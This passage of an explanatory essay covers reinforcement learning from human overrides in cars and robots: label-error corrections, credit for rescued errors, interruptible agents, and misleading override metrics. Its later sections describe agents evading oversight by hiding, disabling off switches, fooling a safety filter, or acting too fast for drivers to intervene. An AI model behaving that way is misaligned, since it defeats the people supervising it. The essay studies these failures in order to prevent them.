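$$\text{flagged: } \frac{\text{specificity}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}, \qquad \text{dismissed: } -\frac{1 - \text{specificity}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

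The poor review has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.75. A flagged override therefore costs 5, and a dismissed one earns a bonus of 1.67. For unnecessary overrides, the two cancel:

$$0.25 \times 5 - 0.75 \times 1.67 = 0.$$

For necessary ones, the average is

$$0.40 \times 5 - 0.60 \times 1.67 = 1.$$

The three turns now score 0.90, 1.00 and 0.80, exactly as if every label had been right.

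The correction depends on accurate error rates, which come from a reference sample. If the true sensitivity is 0.30 but the company uses 0.40, the risky turn ties with the assertive one, and if the true sensitivity is any lower, the risky turn wins. The correction also requires the rates to be the same for every kind of behavior. A replay may have a sensitivity of 0.80 overall but only 0.30 for turns into small gaps, because it assumes that other drivers brake promptly. The correction would then be wrong for those turns, where it matters most.

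Large penalties and bonuses also make learning noisy, because the car needs many examples before they average out. With the more accurate replay from earlier (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.97), the penalty is only 1.26 and the bonus 0.04. With a large bonus, the car could also gain by provoking overrides of a kind that the review always dismisses.

### Credit for being rescued

*ReF-HIL* (2026) points out that success after a human recovery can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier errors. In the peg example, the robot's last step before the takeover comes 30 steps before the end. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount of 0.97 per step, that step gets credit of $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$. If the peg would have jammed without help, it should have received no credit.

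*Q-OIL* could easily make this worse, because it adds a reward bonus for actions a human took, to encourage the robot to try similar ones. With a bonus of 0.1 for each of the operator's 15 steps, the credit for the step before the takeover would rise by another 1.19, to about 1.59. A robot that kept the peg straight and finished at step 55 would get only 0.63 at the same point, so training with an ordinary value function would lead the robot to tilt the peg.

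To prevent this, the method trains two value functions, or *critics*:

$$Q_{\text{task}} \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}^{\text{next}}, \qquad Q_{\text{bonus}} \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}^{\text{next}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task and $b$ is the bonus, which is zero when the robot is in control. The robot learns its actions from the second critic. That critic takes its estimate of the future from the first, which never includes a bonus, so the bonus can't spread back to the steps before the takeover. In simulation, performance was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew.

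A two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while one trained by a comparable method without the bonus never succeeded. In a task that involved pouring coffee beans, the first robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the second in three.

Separate critics solve only part of the problem. The first critic still assigns the tilt 0.40, because the task reward includes the success that followed the rescue. *ReF-HIL* describes another method, PACT, that uses successful demonstrations to find stretches where the robot performed poorly and lowers their value. *Q-OIL* doesn't penalize overrides, so a car trained with it wouldn't become overly cautious, but it might prefer the risky turn. The task reward would have to discourage that turn, but collisions can't lower the reward if the driver always prevents them.

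Methods that copy the operator need some protection from bad corrections too. *BEE* (2026) describes one such method, SiLRI, which adjusts how closely the robot imitates people in each situation. *BEE* objects that a single setting per situation is too coarse, because a correction may be reliable in one direction of movement and not in another. For example, an operator might move a gripper to the correct side of a cup but hold it at the wrong height. Some errors come from the handover. *ROVE* cites research on robot hands in which a mismatch at takeover made the hand jump and the robot perform worse afterward. A robot that copies every recorded step would also copy the jump.

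### When every override is right

Overrides can distort learning even if every one is necessary and correctly labeled. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, fetching boxes earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

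Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens after training. Staying indoors may be sensible if people will always have to rescue the robot from the rain, but it is the wrong behavior to have learned if the robot will later have a waterproof cover and no supervisor.

Deleting the interrupted runs doesn't solve the problem, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. In the turning example, deleting every turn the driver overrode would leave only the risky turns that nobody stopped. The risky turn would then have the highest score, 1.1.

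Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior and to use a learning algorithm that can disregard it. Two standard algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of being outside:

- *Q-learning* uses the best action available there, whatever the robot actually did next. Fetching a box is still worth 1, so the shutdowns don't lower the estimate.
- *Sarsa* uses the action that actually followed, including the forced shutdown, so the estimate falls to 0.5.

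Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns the best behavior for a world without interruptions, and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property. In the changed version, the robot updates its estimate with an action its own policy would have chosen, instead of the one the human imposed.

The proof requires that the robot sometimes gets to continue. If a person stops it every time it reaches the door, it never learns the value of fetching a box. The interruptions may become more reliable during training, but they can't be certain from the start. A company can't let a car continue toward a pedestrian on a public road to train it, so the condition is hard to meet where overrides matter most.

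*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that unmodified policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly toward higher reward, lack this property, although a simple change sometimes provides it.

### Avoiding the override instead of the harm

A system that loses reward when people override it can gain by preventing the override without removing the danger. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two ways of doing this. The system can steer toward situations where people are less able to intervene, for example by hiding from them or disabling an off switch. Or it can choose actions that don't trigger an intervention, such as ones that look harmless to the supervisor. They cite an experiment in which a program learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

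Algorithms that try out whole policies and keep the ones with the most reward can learn both. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning learns neither, because it ignores any replacement of its actions. For the same reason, a robot trained with Q-learning won't learn to avoid damage to its motors if the damage only changes which actions it can carry out.

The proof doesn't cover training methods that reduce the reward when a human overrides the system. A human replacing the action doesn't itself affect what Q-learning learns, but a lower reward does. When each override reduces the reward by 1, as in RLIF, avoiding overrides becomes part of the task.

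Suppose the car learns to make the risky turn so abruptly that the driver reacts in time in only 10 percent of cases, down from 30. With a penalty on every override, the risky turn now scores 1.0, higher than the timid one. The 20 percent of cases in which the driver no longer reacts in time become missed overrides, and better labels can't correct this because there is no override to label. The company has to record the resulting collisions and near misses and penalize them much more heavily than overrides. In the driving simulations by Wu and colleagues, a takeover and a collision carried the same penalty, so the penalties alone did not favor being stopped over crashing.

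Removing the penalty can produce the opposite fault. When Huang and colleagues did so, their car tended to drive straight toward the edge of the road and reached its destination in only 2 percent of test runs. They attribute this to the car's value estimates, which included the driver's help and so were high for getting into trouble and being rescued. This result also comes from a single training run, but together with the motionless car it shows how much the penalty can matter.

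A falling override rate is weak evidence that training is working, because overrides also become rarer when the car moves less or when the driver can't react in time.

### One simulator for labels and training

A company may use the same simulator to label overrides and to train the next version of its software. Any danger missing from the simulator is then missing from both the labels and the training. Suppose the simulated drivers always brake promptly. The replay labels many necessary overrides of a risky turn as unnecessary, so the software is not penalized for those turns. The turn also works when the software practices in the simulator, because the car behind always stops in time.

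Simulator errors are worse than ordinary labeling errors because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. If the simulator scores one maneuver in a hundred too high, the software may learn to use that maneuver often. World models that show failed grasps as successes create the same danger for robots.

The published figures could improve at the same time. Suppose the old software makes 1,000 assertive turns. The driver overrides 200 of them, all unnecessarily, and the replay wrongly labels 50 of those overrides necessary. The new software makes 1,000 risky turns. The driver overrides 300 of them, all necessarily, but the simulated drivers brake so well that the replay labels only 30 necessary. The reported number of necessary overrides falls from 50 to 30, while the true number rises from 0 to 300. In this case the raw count of overrides would still show a problem, because it rises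 from 200 to 300.

Track tests and randomly withheld overrides are better checks than a second simulator, which may share the mistaken assumption. The company should keep some of these cases out of training. Once engineers have adjusted the software until it passes a particular test, passing that test again is weak evidence of how the software will handle a turn it wasn't trained on.
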